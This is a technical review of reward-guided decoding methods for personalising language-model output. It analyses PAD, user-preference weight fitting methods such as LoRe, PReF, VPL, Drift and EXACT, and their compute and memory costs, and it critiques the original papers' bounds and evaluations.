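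Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, reply that ordinary reward models judge unfinished responses well if the text stops in the right place. Their method lets the base model write until it becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where one idea ends and another begins. The reward model then scores the text so far, and the system either keeps the new segment or draws another. On a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, scores at these points ranked chosen and rejected responses almost as accurately as scores for full responses, and more accurately than a weighted reward computed from a DPO model's probabilities. This is good evidence for scoring in segments, but it does not support scoring after every token, because text that stops after a token such as "Briefly" does not express a complete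 idea.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) gives more indirect support to scoring larger pieces. Its method writes several versions of a block of tokens, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and continues from there. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat best-of-$k$ selection with the same computing budget in all 16 combinations of eight base models and two sets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. This suggests that the reward model's scores for unfinished answers were informative, since choosing blocks by arbitrary scores should have done worse than choosing among finished answers.

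PAD scores single tokens, so it needs a different justification, most of which *GenARM* provides. The paper proves that any ordinary reward, up to a constant for each prompt, can be written in exactly one way as a sum of token log-probabilities. The representation is unique because next-token probabilities must sum to one at every step, so reward cannot be moved from one token to another. The same argument applies to PAD's log-ratio when the weight is 1, because the reference model is fixed.

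The log-ratio of a fragment then has a definite meaning, because a model's probability for a fragment is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. If answers opening with "Briefly" make up 10% of the reference model's output and 22% of the tuned model's, the log-ratio of "Briefly" is $\log 2.2$, or about 0.8. Both *GenARM* and *ARGS* trained their reward models on complete responses, but GPT-4 preferred *GenARM*'s answers on 65% of 300 prompts and *ARGS*'s on 26%.

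This defence has two gaps. One is that a trained model can still divide the credit badly, and the first tokens are a particular worry. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that DPO's loss counts every token equally, so in a long response the many later tokens outweigh the few early ones. But the early tokens matter most for steering, because they set the direction of the answer and the model is least certain about them. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports results consistent with this for a beam-search version of its method. Allocating more of the budget to early blocks beat an even split on all four models tested, and an even split beat allocating more to late blocks.

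The argument also holds only when the strength and the weight are both 1. Suppose the KL coefficient is 1 and there are two possible openings, A and B. Every answer that follows A has a reward of $\log 5$. After B, half the answers have a reward of $\log 9$ and half have zero. The average of $e^r$ is 5 in both cases, so the two openings have equal log-ratios, and doubling the strength keeps them equal. But for a user who cares twice as much, the rewards themselves double, and the averages become 25 for A and 41 for B. B is now the better opening, because a strongly tuned model would go on to write the good half of its answers. PAD's rule doesn't account for this, so a strength of 2 only approximates a stronger preference.

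Developers can test their own reward model for this problem before generating any text. They can cut held-out pairs of chosen and rejected responses at several lengths and count how often the partial sum of weighted log-ratios is higher for the chosen one. Accuracy should start near 50%, since many openings are interchangeable, and climb steadily as the partial responses get longer. If it stays near 50% until the last few tokens, the reward model can rank finished answers but will be of little use for steering.

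## Finding the weights for an unseen preference or a new user

The decoding loop needs a preference vector $w$ before it can score tokens. If a user states a preference in words, PAD's head converts the words into $w$. Many users never describe what they like, so the system has to infer $w$ from the answers they have picked.

### A preference stated in new words

Suppose a user asks for "poetic" answers, and no training label contained that word. The preference head still computes 4,096 numbers from it. Chen and colleagues argue that these numbers should work if the new preference is close to one the system has learned, and they support this with a bound:

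$$Q^*_{n+1}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_{n+1}(s,a)\ \le\ H\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\lVert w_{n+1}-w_j\rVert$$

The left side is the reward this user loses because the system reuses what it learned for preferences 1 to $n$ instead of solving the new one from scratch. On the right, $H$ is the number of tokens, $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest token feature vector, and the last factor is the distance from the new preference vector to the nearest learned one. With 100 tokens, $\phi_{\max}=1$ and a distance of 0.1, the user would lose at most 10 points of reward. That would be a small loss, since an answer's total reward can range from −100 to 100 if $w$ has length 1.

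The argument comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016). Their agent keeps an optimal policy for each earlier task. On a new task, it uses the new weights to estimate the value of each action under every old policy, then takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that this does at least as well as the best old policy, minus a term for errors in the estimated values. PAD doesn't keep a set of policies like this, so the guarantee doesn't cover PAD as Chen and colleagues built it.

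The printed theorem also mistakenly ranks tokens by their value under the old preferences, so the new weights never affect the choice, and it leaves out the allowance for estimation errors. The right side of its bound should be twice as large, because moving from the old weights to the new ones can lower the value of the old plan by $H\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between them and raise the value of the best plan by the same amount. After this correction, if all the preference vectors have length 1, the bound is uninformative once the new vector is more than 60 degrees from every learned one.

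The bound also takes $w_{n+1}$ as given, which is a more practical gap. Barreto and colleagues make the same assumption to keep their theory simple, but they then learn the weights from rewards on the new task. PAD has only the head's estimate of them. If the head places "poetic" next to "verbose", the distance will be small but the text will be long-winded.

Chen and colleagues tested PAD on three dimensions that they describe as unseen in training: expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. Choosing one end of each gives eight combinations. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of an unsteered Llama 3. On all eight combinations, PAD had a higher win rate than both writing the preference into the prompt and MetaAligner, which uses a second model to rewrite the answer. The paper shows the win rates only in a chart.

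However, most of these dimensions were not very new. The training labels included complexity, verbosity and correctness, which are close to "expert", "informative" and "factual". Only "creative" has no close match, unless humour counts as one. The result is decent evidence that PAD can handle new words for familiar qualities, but only weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones. It also doesn't show whether the preference head was responsible for the result, because the backbone may have used the description in its prompt. The grading may also have been unsuitable. Under the sample grading prompt in the paper's appendix, GPT-4 is to reward creativity and level of detail, and the prompt doesn't mention a user's preference. If Chen and colleagues used that prompt here, it would have penalised good answers for users who wanted concise, factual text.

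### Fitting the weights to a user's choices

When only the choices are known, the frozen features make the problem simple. For each comparison $i$, subtract the rejected response's features from those of the chosen one to get a difference vector $d_i$. The best weights minimise

$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-w^{\top}d_i}\big)+\frac{c}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty that keeps the weights small. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is plain logistic regression.

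Take two features, technical and brief, and a new user who has made three choices. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison | Technical difference | Brief difference | Predicted chance of the user's choice, $c=1$ | Same, $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 64% | 74% |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 72% | 96% |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 48% | 60% |

With $c=1$ the best weights are 0.50 for technical and 0.43 for brief, and the model narrowly gets the third choice wrong. With $c=0.1$ they are 1.45 and 1.84, which fits all three choices but makes brevity matter more than technical language. Three comparisons are too few to tell which weights are closer to the truth. With no penalty, there are no best weights, because weights of 1 and 1.5 already rank every pair correctly and each doubling lowers the loss further.

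With 4,096 weights, some setting will almost certainly fit a PRISM participant's few comparisons perfectly, even if the person chose at random. A system for real users therefore needs far fewer weights or a good starting point. One could replace the penalty $\lVert w\rVert^2$ with $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$, where $w_0$ is the vector that the preference head computes from the user's description. The user's choices would then adjust the weights computed from that description.

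### Four ways to represent a user

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of weights by learning a small set of basic rewards that all users share. It starts from an existing reward model, which represents each answer as 4,096 numbers, and trains a linear layer that turns these into the basic rewards. Each user gets one weight per basic reward. For a new user, the basic rewards stay fixed and only the weights change. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, which stops them from growing without limit. But without negative weights, the method can only fit someone who dislikes what others like if one of the basic rewards favours the opposite.

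Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the same weighted sum but allows weights of any sign and controls their size with the penalty above. Training the basic rewards and the users' weights together is unstable, so they first factorise the table of who preferred which answer and start training from the result. The factorisation works only if many people judge the same pairs. PRISM has no such overlap, so they used language models to simulate 50 opinions per prompt. With 40 comparisons from each new user, using more than six basic rewards added little benefit.

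Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids fitting weights to each new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that maps a user's comparisons to a normal distribution over a hidden vector. The reward model scores answers using a vector drawn from that distribution. A reimplementation of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses the centre of the distribution at test time so predictions don't vary at random. VPL can fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a very flexible reward model may learn to ignore the hidden vector when comparisons are sparse, and so score answers the same way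 for every user.

*PAL* (2024) places users and answers in one space. Each user has an ideal point, which is a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes, and an answer scores higher the closer it lies to that point. Scoring by distance can therefore capture a preference for moderately technical text, which a linear reward on a "technical" feature can't do because it always favours more of the feature or always less. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version's reward is linear in the user's weights, which makes it a special case of their own formula.

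| Method | What represents the user | What happens when a new user arrives |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative weights on shared rewards, summing to 1 | Fit the weights |
| PReF | Weights of any sign on shared rewards | Fit the weights by logistic regression |
| VPL | A hidden vector with a measure of uncertainty | Run the encoder on the user's comparisons |
| PAL | An ideal point mixed from prototypes | Fit the mix |

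### How many comparisons they need

Bose and colleagues measured how often each method predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data:

| New users | Comparisons per new user | One shared reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

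The first row favours LoRe because each simulated user is a mix of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, which is the form LoRe assumes. The pairs are also easy, since each compares the user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite. On the Reddit summaries, which real people judged, LoRe beats one shared reward by 2.4 points. The PRISM result is much more impressive, perhaps suspiciously so. Four comparisons raised accuracy by 10 points, and LoRe reached 71.0% both on participants it had trained on and on new ones, while PAL fell from 70.8% to 59.0%.

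Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, using users that a language model played:

| Comparisons per new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

They describe these figures in the text as a measure of how well each reward ranks pairs of answers, but in the caption as win rates for generated text. VPL does well with five comparisons and stops improving after ten. Bose and colleagues likewise found that VPL gained little from extra comparisons. VPL's encoder stays fixed after training, whereas LoRe and PReF refit the weights after each answer. So VPL is a reasonable choice for someone who will answer only five questions, provided that it has not collapsed to a single reward.

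A later comparison reverses the order. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same kind of very diverse simulated users and reports 90.5% for one shared reward on new users. PAL (89.3%), LoRe (88.6%), VPL (86.9%) and PReF (81.1%) all did worse than this unpersonalised reward. PReF had reached 94.4% on the users it trained on, which suggests that it overfitted to them. The setups clearly differed, because the original reward model, with no further training, scored 58.9% in this paper and 76.1% in Bose and colleagues' paper.

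In all three papers, the researchers' own method ranked first, at least after it had ten comparisons to work with. (The 2026 paper's method scored 95.1%.) These rankings are therefore not a good basis for choosing a method. It is safer to train one shared reward model on the same data and check that the personalised version beats it on people left out of training.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

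Some comparisons teach more than others. If a user has already picked the more technical answer five times, a sixth question of the same kind is mostly wasted. Shenfeld and colleagues score each possible question by how uncertain the model's prediction is:

$$u(d)=\sqrt{d^{\top}A^{-1}d},\qquad A=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_id_i^{\top}+c\,I$$

Here $d$ is the feature difference between the two candidate answers, $p_i$ is the predicted chance of the user's choice in past comparison $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each past comparison adds to $A$ in the direction it tested, which lowers the uncertainty about similar questions. It adds most when $p_i$ was near 50%.

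In the example with $c=1$, the uncertainty is 0.67 for a pair of answers that differ by 1 only in technical language, and 0.80 for a pair that differ by 1 only in brevity. The next question should therefore offer a long and a short answer that are equally technical. Shenfeld and colleagues generate such a pair instead of searching for one. They find the direction with the highest uncertainty, then steer one answer along it and the other in the opposite direction.

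Fifteen comparisons chosen using this rule worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. That reduction could keep most new users from abandoning the setup. VPL can also use the width of its distribution to choose comparisons, and Poddar and colleagues report that it then needs significantly fewer questions.

### Drift: weights from an average

All of these methods need training data from many users. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using about 40 named attributes, such as "concise", "emotional" and "old-fashioned". To score an answer for "emotional", it takes the answer's log-probability under the system prompt "You are an emotional AI assistant" and subtracts its log-probability under "You are an AI assistant". A small language model can compute this without training, and adding an attribute requires only a new one-sentence prompt. This gives a separate log-ratio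 for each attribute, which PAD's formula requires and a single backbone can't provide.

The weights come from maximising the total margin over the user's comparisons, with the weight vector held to length 1:

$$\max_{\lVert p\rVert=1}\ p^{\top}\sum_i d_i$$

The solution is the sum of the difference vectors, scaled to length 1. In the earlier example, the sums are 2 for technical and 1 for brief, so the weights are 0.89 and 0.45. Drift therefore weights each attribute by how much more of it the user's chosen answers had, on average, than the rejected ones. A new comparison adds one more term to the sum.

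Kim and colleagues derive Drift's weights from the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a larger margin always means a higher probability. This is true for one pair, but with several pairs, maximising the total margin differs from maximising the likelihood, because it gives just as much credit for widening a margin that is already large. Drift's weights point in the direction that logistic regression approaches as the penalty $c$ becomes very large. This probably explains why the method works well with little data, since an average can't overfit noise very much. But an average also counts overlapping attributes twice. If "concise" and "direct" rise in the same answers, both get full weight, whereas logistic regression would split the weight between them.

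The paper reports that logistic regression was unstable and less accurate. But the version it tested labels each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, as if they were unrelated, and the published comparison covers only one participant. The result therefore isn't evidence against logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected responses.

Drift predicted simulated personas' choices better with 50 examples than a reward model did with 500. The evidence from real people is thinner, coming from six PRISM participants who had each supplied more than 50 comparisons. With 40 training examples, Drift was much more accurate than the reward models, which performed close to chance. Kim and colleagues described Drift as significantly better than RLHF baselines in the preprint's abstract, but called its performance "comparable" to standard RLHF in the version published that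 November.

Drift's named attributes make the result easy to inspect. One participant, who used language models only to learn a language, scored 1.46 for "concise" and about −1.1 each for "exclamatory" and "proverb", which is plausible for a learner who wants simple sentences. A user could read and correct such a list, which nobody could do with VPL's hidden vector.

### When one person's preferences depend on the topic

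Every method so far, apart from PAL's second version, gives a person one set of weights for all subjects. *EXACT* challenges this because a person may want terse answers about code and long ones about relationships, and averaged weights would suit neither subject.

The method uses 42 attributes, modelled on Drift's. For each of a user's past comparisons, it selects three attributes one at a time. At each step it tries every attribute in the prompt and keeps the one that most increases the base model's log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It stores the three attributes with the original prompt. When a new prompt arrives, the method finds the most similar stored prompt and appends its attributes to the new one as a line of text, for instance "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". Generation uses no second model or preference vector, so this is automated prompting,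 not reward-guided decoding.

On PRISM, EXACT predicted choices more accurately than Drift with all three base models:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices pasted into the prompt | 57.2% | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| A reward model for each user | 54.8% | 58.9% | 49.6% |
| Drift | 59.0% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| EXACT | 66.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% |

Each run behind these figures sampled only ten users with about 20 comparisons each and kept a fifth for testing, which leaves roughly 40 test comparisons. With so few, chance alone would make an accuracy of 66% vary by about 7.5 points from run to run. The paper reports a spread of 1 point or less across its three runs, which is far too small for independent samples of that size, so it can't be a good guide to the uncertainty. Even pooling all three runs gives only about 120 test comparisons and a standard error of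 more than 4 points for each method.

The data split may also favour EXACT. The researchers split each person's comparisons at random, but PRISM often has several comparisons for the same prompt, so a test comparison can share its prompt, and even its chosen answer, with a training comparison. EXACT would look up that prompt and reuse the attributes fitted to it, while Drift averages over everything and gains much less from the overlap. Splitting by prompt would remove this advantage.

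The direct evidence that preferences depend on topic is at most suggestive. When EXACT used one fixed set of attributes per person instead of looking up a similar prompt, its accuracy on Reddit summaries with Llama fell from 65.1% to 57.4%. That test may suffer from the same overlap. For one person in that dataset, the lookup matched ten test prompts to only two of eight stored ones, so it separated topics only coarsely. The paper's examples also have other possible explanations. One person chose step-by-step instructions for cooking lasagne and flowing advice for last-minute studying. But the rejected lasagne answer said only that there are many great recipes and that it depends on personal preference, which most people would reject whether or not they liked numbered steps.

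The paper also offers a theorem that pooling topics causes an error that more data can't remove. The theorem is about the average position of a person's prompts in an embedding space, not the person's preferences, so it applies to preferences only if they differ wherever topics do.

Even so, some people's tastes probably vary by subject, and a system with fitted weights can allow for this without fitting each topic independently. Someone with 20 comparisons across four topics has only five for each, too few to fit from scratch. A reasonable compromise is to fit one overall vector $\bar w$ for the person, then fit each topic's weights with the penalty $\frac{c}{2}\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2$. This keeps the weights for a topic with two comparisons close to the person's general taste, but lets the weights for a topic with fifty move well away from it.

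## What it costs to run several models together

PAD runs a model three times for every token it writes. The base model supplies the candidate tokens and their probabilities, and the tuned backbone and the reference model supply the two halves of the log-ratio. In tests by Chen and colleagues, steering took roughly twice the time and memory of ordinary decoding. Steering adds this overhead to every token, whereas fine-tuning is done once per user.

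### The work behind one token

At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with $N$ parameters needs $2N$ bytes for its weights. Llama 3 8B has 8.03 billion parameters, so its weights take 16.1 GB.

Each model also needs a key-value cache. In every layer the network computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. They stay the same as the text grows, so a program can store them and process only the newest token at each step. The storage per token is

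$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{numbers per head}\times 2\ \text{bytes}$$

For each token, Llama 3 8B caches a key and a value in each of the 8 key-value heads in its 32 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes, so a token takes 131,072 bytes. PAD allows a prompt of 2,048 tokens and an answer of 128, which together fill 285 MB. The tuned backbone and the reference model can't share a cache, because tuning changes the keys and values.

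A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Attention over a full cache adds about 7%, which the table does not include.

| | Base model alone | PAD, three sets of weights | PAD, two sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16.1 GB | 48.2 GB | 32.2 GB |
| Full caches | 0.3 GB | 0.9 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Operations per token | 16 billion | 48 billion | 48 billion |

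With a single user, arithmetic hardly affects the speed. The GPU has to read all the weights from its memory on every pass, and the 80 GB SXM version of the H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second. A pass therefore takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than 0.02 milliseconds. As a result, processing two texts together takes almost no longer than processing one.

Guidance would take far more computation without caches. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) points out that without a cache, a reward model has to reprocess the whole text for each candidate token. With 10 candidates at each step and a 128-token answer, that means processing 82,560 tokens, not counting the prompt, compared with 1,280 with a cache. PAD needs to process only 128 per model, because one pass gives log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

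In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested FaRMA, a reward model that also scores every possible next token in one pass. Generating 100 summaries of Reddit posts took 2 minutes with plain decoding, 5 with FaRMA, and 32 with *ARGS*, which scores 10 candidate tokens separately. FaRMA's summaries also had a higher average reward than those from *ARGS*, 2.05 against 1.46.

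### PAD's measurements on one H100

| Method | Time | Relative to base | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, greedy | 120 s | 1.0 | 16,950 MB |
| Guided, greedy | 256 s | 2.1 | 34,045 MB |
| Guided, sampling | 358 s | 3.0 | 34,045 MB |
| Best of 10 answers | 1,250 s | 10.4 | 34,045 MB |

Chen and colleagues don't state how many answers these times cover, so only the ratios are informative.

The memory figures match two sets of weights plus caches and some working space. Three sets would need at least 48 GB. A switchable LoRA adapter would explain this, since it lets the tuned backbone and the reference model share one stored set of weights. The program can also run both in one batch, where each layer multiplies both inputs $h$ by $W$ and adds the adapter's correction $BAh$ only for the tuned backbone. Because reading the weights takes most of the time, the two passes would take about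 as long as one. This fits the measured ratio of 2.1 better than three separate passes would.

The same figures would also fit a program that skips the reference model and adds the tuned backbone's log-probabilities directly. That would push the expert's answer toward "solar", as in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and anyone reusing it should check whether it runs the reference model. A quick test is to steer with an untrained adapter, which should make every log-ratio zero and leave the base model's text unchanged. If the text changes, the reference model is missing.

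Sampling takes 40% longer than greedy decoding in the table, although both need the same passes per token and drawing a random token takes almost no time. The sampled answers may have been longer. The paper's appendix describes both methods as taking about double the base model's time, which is wrong for sampling.

Best-of-10 selection can be faster than its reported time. Ten greedy runs of the base model would take 1,200 seconds, so the program almost certainly generated the answers one after another. Generating them in one batch would take little longer than generating one, and ten full caches need only 2.9 GB. Selection could therefore be faster than steering on an idle GPU. The total amount of computation matters more when the GPU is busy, and steering needs only 3 token-passes for each token of the final answer, while selection needs 30 if the tuned backbone and the reference model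 score all ten answers.

A second GPU could remove most of PAD's delay, though the total work would stay the same. The log-ratio depends only on the text so far, so the reward model can run while the base model is still computing its candidates. *ARGS* can't overlap the two steps, because its reward model needs the candidates before it can run. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) gives this as one reason why *ARGS* and cascade reward sampling are slow.

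Using the reference model as the base model would save more, because one set of parameters could then fill all three roles. If the base and reference passes also used the same prompt, they would be identical, leaving only two passes to run, which fit in one batch. But with a weight and strength of 1, the output would then be the same as the tuned backbone's, so this setup only makes sense when the weights vary between users.

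*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) trains no reward model. It compares the base model's predictions with and without a written principle in the prompt, and uses the difference to steer the output. Peak memory with the Vicuna model was about 14 GB whether or not guidance was used. However, the method can't learn preferences that users show in their choices but haven't put into words.

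### Serving ten thousand users

All users share PAD's models. Each user adds only a preference vector of 4,096 numbers (8 KB), plus caches while the system is writing an answer. The alternative is to give each user a private adapter. The table assumes that each adapter is as large as the one on PAD's backbone, about 21 million numbers, and that conversations are as long as PAD allows.

| | Steering | One adapter per user |
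|---|---|---|
| Storage for 10,000 users | 82 MB | 420 GB |
| Shared weights | 32.2 GB | 16.1 GB |
| GPU memory with 32 users at once | 59.6 GB | 26.5 GB |
| Most users at once in 80 GB | About 55 | About 195 |
| Training runs for new users | None | 10,000 |

Steering needs much less storage than keeping an adapter for each person, but the adapters' 420 GB fits on one ordinary disk, and a server only has to load the adapters of people who are using it. Steering does worse on GPU memory, which is scarcer, because it needs a second set of weights, plus three caches per person.

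Batching is simpler with steering because every user's text goes through the same matrices and the system applies $w$ at the end. With private adapters, each user's text needs different small matrices, which requires specialised software. Steering is still slower, because the GPU has to read nearly everything it holds at each step. With 32 users, that reading takes at least 17.8 milliseconds per step for steering and 7.9 for adapters.

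Over a 128-token answer, the difference comes to about 40 milliseconds of GPU time per user. Steering's two extra models also have to read the prompt. The GPU processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the speed of this step. A full prompt takes each model 33 trillion operations, or at least 33 milliseconds. Altogether, steering adds about a tenth of a second per answer.

If each of the 10,000 users asks ten questions a day, steering adds about 3 hours of GPU time a day. If training one adapter takes a minute, training all of them takes 167 hours, about as much as steering adds in two months. The steering estimate uses theoretical minimum generation times, and real servers are slower, so the break-even point would probably come sooner. Steering takes less GPU time for people who ask few questions or whose adapters would need frequent retraining, while steady, heavy users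 are better served by adapters.

Rezk and colleagues assume that computing limits make it necessary to deploy reward-guided decoding instead of fine-tuning for each user. The example supports this only for some patterns of use. Methods that build each user's adapter from shared parts weaken the assumption further. Sui and colleagues' system, for example, stores eight numbers per user, less than PAD does, and needs no separate reward model during generation. By contrast, *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, by Bu, Jung and colleagues, fine-tunes on each user's data and also steers generation, so it requires both training for each user and extra computation during generation.

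### A smaller reward model

Shrinking the reward model is the most direct way to reduce the overhead. Llama 3.2 1B has 1.24 billion parameters and splits text into the same tokens as Llama 3 8B. Using it as PAD's backbone would cut the second set of weights from 16.1 GB to 2.5 GB. Steering would then add about 15% to the time per token for a single user, if the tuned and reference passes ran in one batch.

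Whether the smaller model steers well enough is less certain. Rashid, Wu and colleagues tried a half-size FaRMA on 50 dialogue prompts with a 2.8-billion-parameter base model:

| Method | Average reward | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1.18 | 2 min |
| FaRMA, half size | 1.41 | 3 min |
| FaRMA, same size as the base model | 1.80 | 5 min |

The smaller model kept a little over a third of the gain, and even that could be due to chance, because the standard errors on these averages are 0.12 to 0.18.

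Li and colleagues' results for cascade reward sampling are more discouraging. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size, GPT-4 rated the answers 6.28 out of 10 on average, against 5.26 without steering. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the rating was 5.48. Claude 3 rated those answers 6.26, below the 6.49 it gave the unsteered ones. But the two reward models came from different developers, so size may not be the only reason the smaller one did worse.

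Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* with models trained specifically to score unfinished text. They found that a scoring model with 4 billion parameters could steer base models with 8 and 14 billion. Lin and colleagues likewise report that a small PARM can guide a larger model. All of these tests concern general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A small backbone is probably less accurate at scoring text for preferences such as "poetic" or "for a ten-year-old", so a developer should test it on preferences missing from the training data before switching to it.

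### Steering only some of the tokens

Running the reward model helps little when the next token is nearly certain, as "America" is after "the United States of". Hu and colleagues therefore run it only when the base model's next-token distribution has high entropy. Entropy is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

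Performance usually peaked with 20% to 80% of the tokens steered, and steering more sometimes made the text worse. Steering about 20% matched choosing the best of eight complete answers, with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random did less well, so entropy is a useful way to choose them. Steering only the first tokens of an answer worked fairly well for safety but poorly for helpfulness. A reward model separate from the one used for steering scored the answers, and a check with GPT-4o showed the same trends.

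Steering only some of the tokens would save PAD time but hardly any arithmetic. When the reward model runs again after a gap, it still needs keys and values for the tokens it skipped. It can process them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once per gap instead of once per token. By PAD's timings, steering a fifth of the tokens would take about 147 seconds instead of 256, but the number of operations per token would stay close to 48 billion. Hu and colleagues' method saves arithmetic as well as time, because its reward model scores each candidate separately and a skipped step avoids all those evaluations.

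The entropy threshold can also make the system skip a token that matters to the user. The best threshold in Hu and colleagues' experiments was usually near 1.0. In the earlier example with "Sure", "Briefly" and "First", the entropy is 1.03, so the system would steer. With "solar", "photovoltaic" and "some", it is 0.83, so the system would not steer, and the expert would get "solar" even though a modest bonus would have changed the word. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the text. For greedy decoding, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens is probably a better guide. If the developer finds that the weighted log-ratios of two candidates almost never differ by more than 3, the system can skip every token where this gap is more than 3, with almost no change to the output.

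An entropy threshold also concentrates the steering on uncertain tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the rewards to be least stable. Hu and colleagues still got good results, which suggests that the rewards for these tokens are useful, at least for general preferences.

### Scoring in segments

Cascade reward sampling also reduces reward-model passes, by scoring a whole segment at a time. Li and colleagues compared the cost of 100 answers of up to 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

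| Method | Base-model passes per answer | Reward-model passes per answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 | 239 min |
| Best of 20 answers | 2,560 | 20 | 235 min |
| Cascade reward sampling | 833 | 39 | 76 min |

Scoring in segments takes about 70% less time than either alternative. But the base model generates more than six tokens for each one the system keeps, because it must redo every rejected segment. At the pace of the best-of-20 run, plain decoding would take about 12 minutes, so cascade reward sampling takes about six times as long as plain decoding, while PAD takes about twice as long. Scoring in segments therefore works well for reward models that score one text at a time, but it would probably slow PAD down.

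Cascade reward sampling also makes answers less varied. Rashid, Wu and colleagues generated ten answers to each dialogue prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.86 with cascade reward sampling and 0.29 with the base model, so someone who asks again under cascade reward sampling will get nearly the same answer.

Batching, which a service with thousands of users depends on, is also harder because segments end at different places in different answers. Li and colleagues ended all the segments in a batch at the same point, set by the average uncertainty. With a Mistral base model, going from one answer at a time to four cut the average reward from 12.2 to 9.7 and raised the number of base-model passes per answer from 568 to 927. GPT-4's rating fell only slightly, from 7.66 to 7.48.

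### Drafting ahead with a small model

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model without changing its output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than checking one. The system keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects, and replaces the rejected token with one generated by the large model.

This also works with greedy PAD. The base model, tuned backbone and reference model can each process the whole draft in one pass, and the system accepts a drafted token only if it has the highest combined score, so the text is identical to what PAD would produce without drafting. If a 1-billion-parameter model drafts four tokens per round, and each round yields three on average, including the replacement for a rejected token, PAD's timings imply that steering would take about 0.9 times as long per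 token as plain decoding. This is only an estimate, and the actual speed depends on the acceptance rate. If the draft model is not adjusted for the user's preferences, its tokens will be rejected most often where steering changes the text, so strong preferences reduce the gain. Rejected drafts also waste computation, which matters on a busy server.

Other systems put the preference into the draft model. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) tunes a small draft model with DPO and changes the acceptance rule so that the output approaches the RLHF solution without tuning the large model. This avoids frequent calls to a reward model. For personal preferences, however, the draft model would have to change with the user, through either private adapters or a preference vector like PAD's.

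In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) use a separate reward model to choose among a small model's drafts. They report up to 28% less delay. They tested this on reasoning benchmarks, mostly mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong for everyone, so the speedup may not carry over to tasks where the best answer depends on the user's preferences.

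*Well Begun is Half Done* describes the arrangement that needs the least computation: a small tuned model drafts only the beginning of the response, and the base model checks the draft and continues alone. In a test on 20 prompts, this method had the lowest average time per token of the guided methods compared. It could suit a preference about the opening, such as "start with the conclusion". It is riskier for a preference like "plain words throughout", because nothing steers the base model back if it drifts into technical language later.

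## What the original experiments found

PAD roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer, so the answers have to be noticeably better to justify using it. Chen and colleagues tested PAD mainly on a version of Llama 3 8B that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences, which left plenty of room for improvement.

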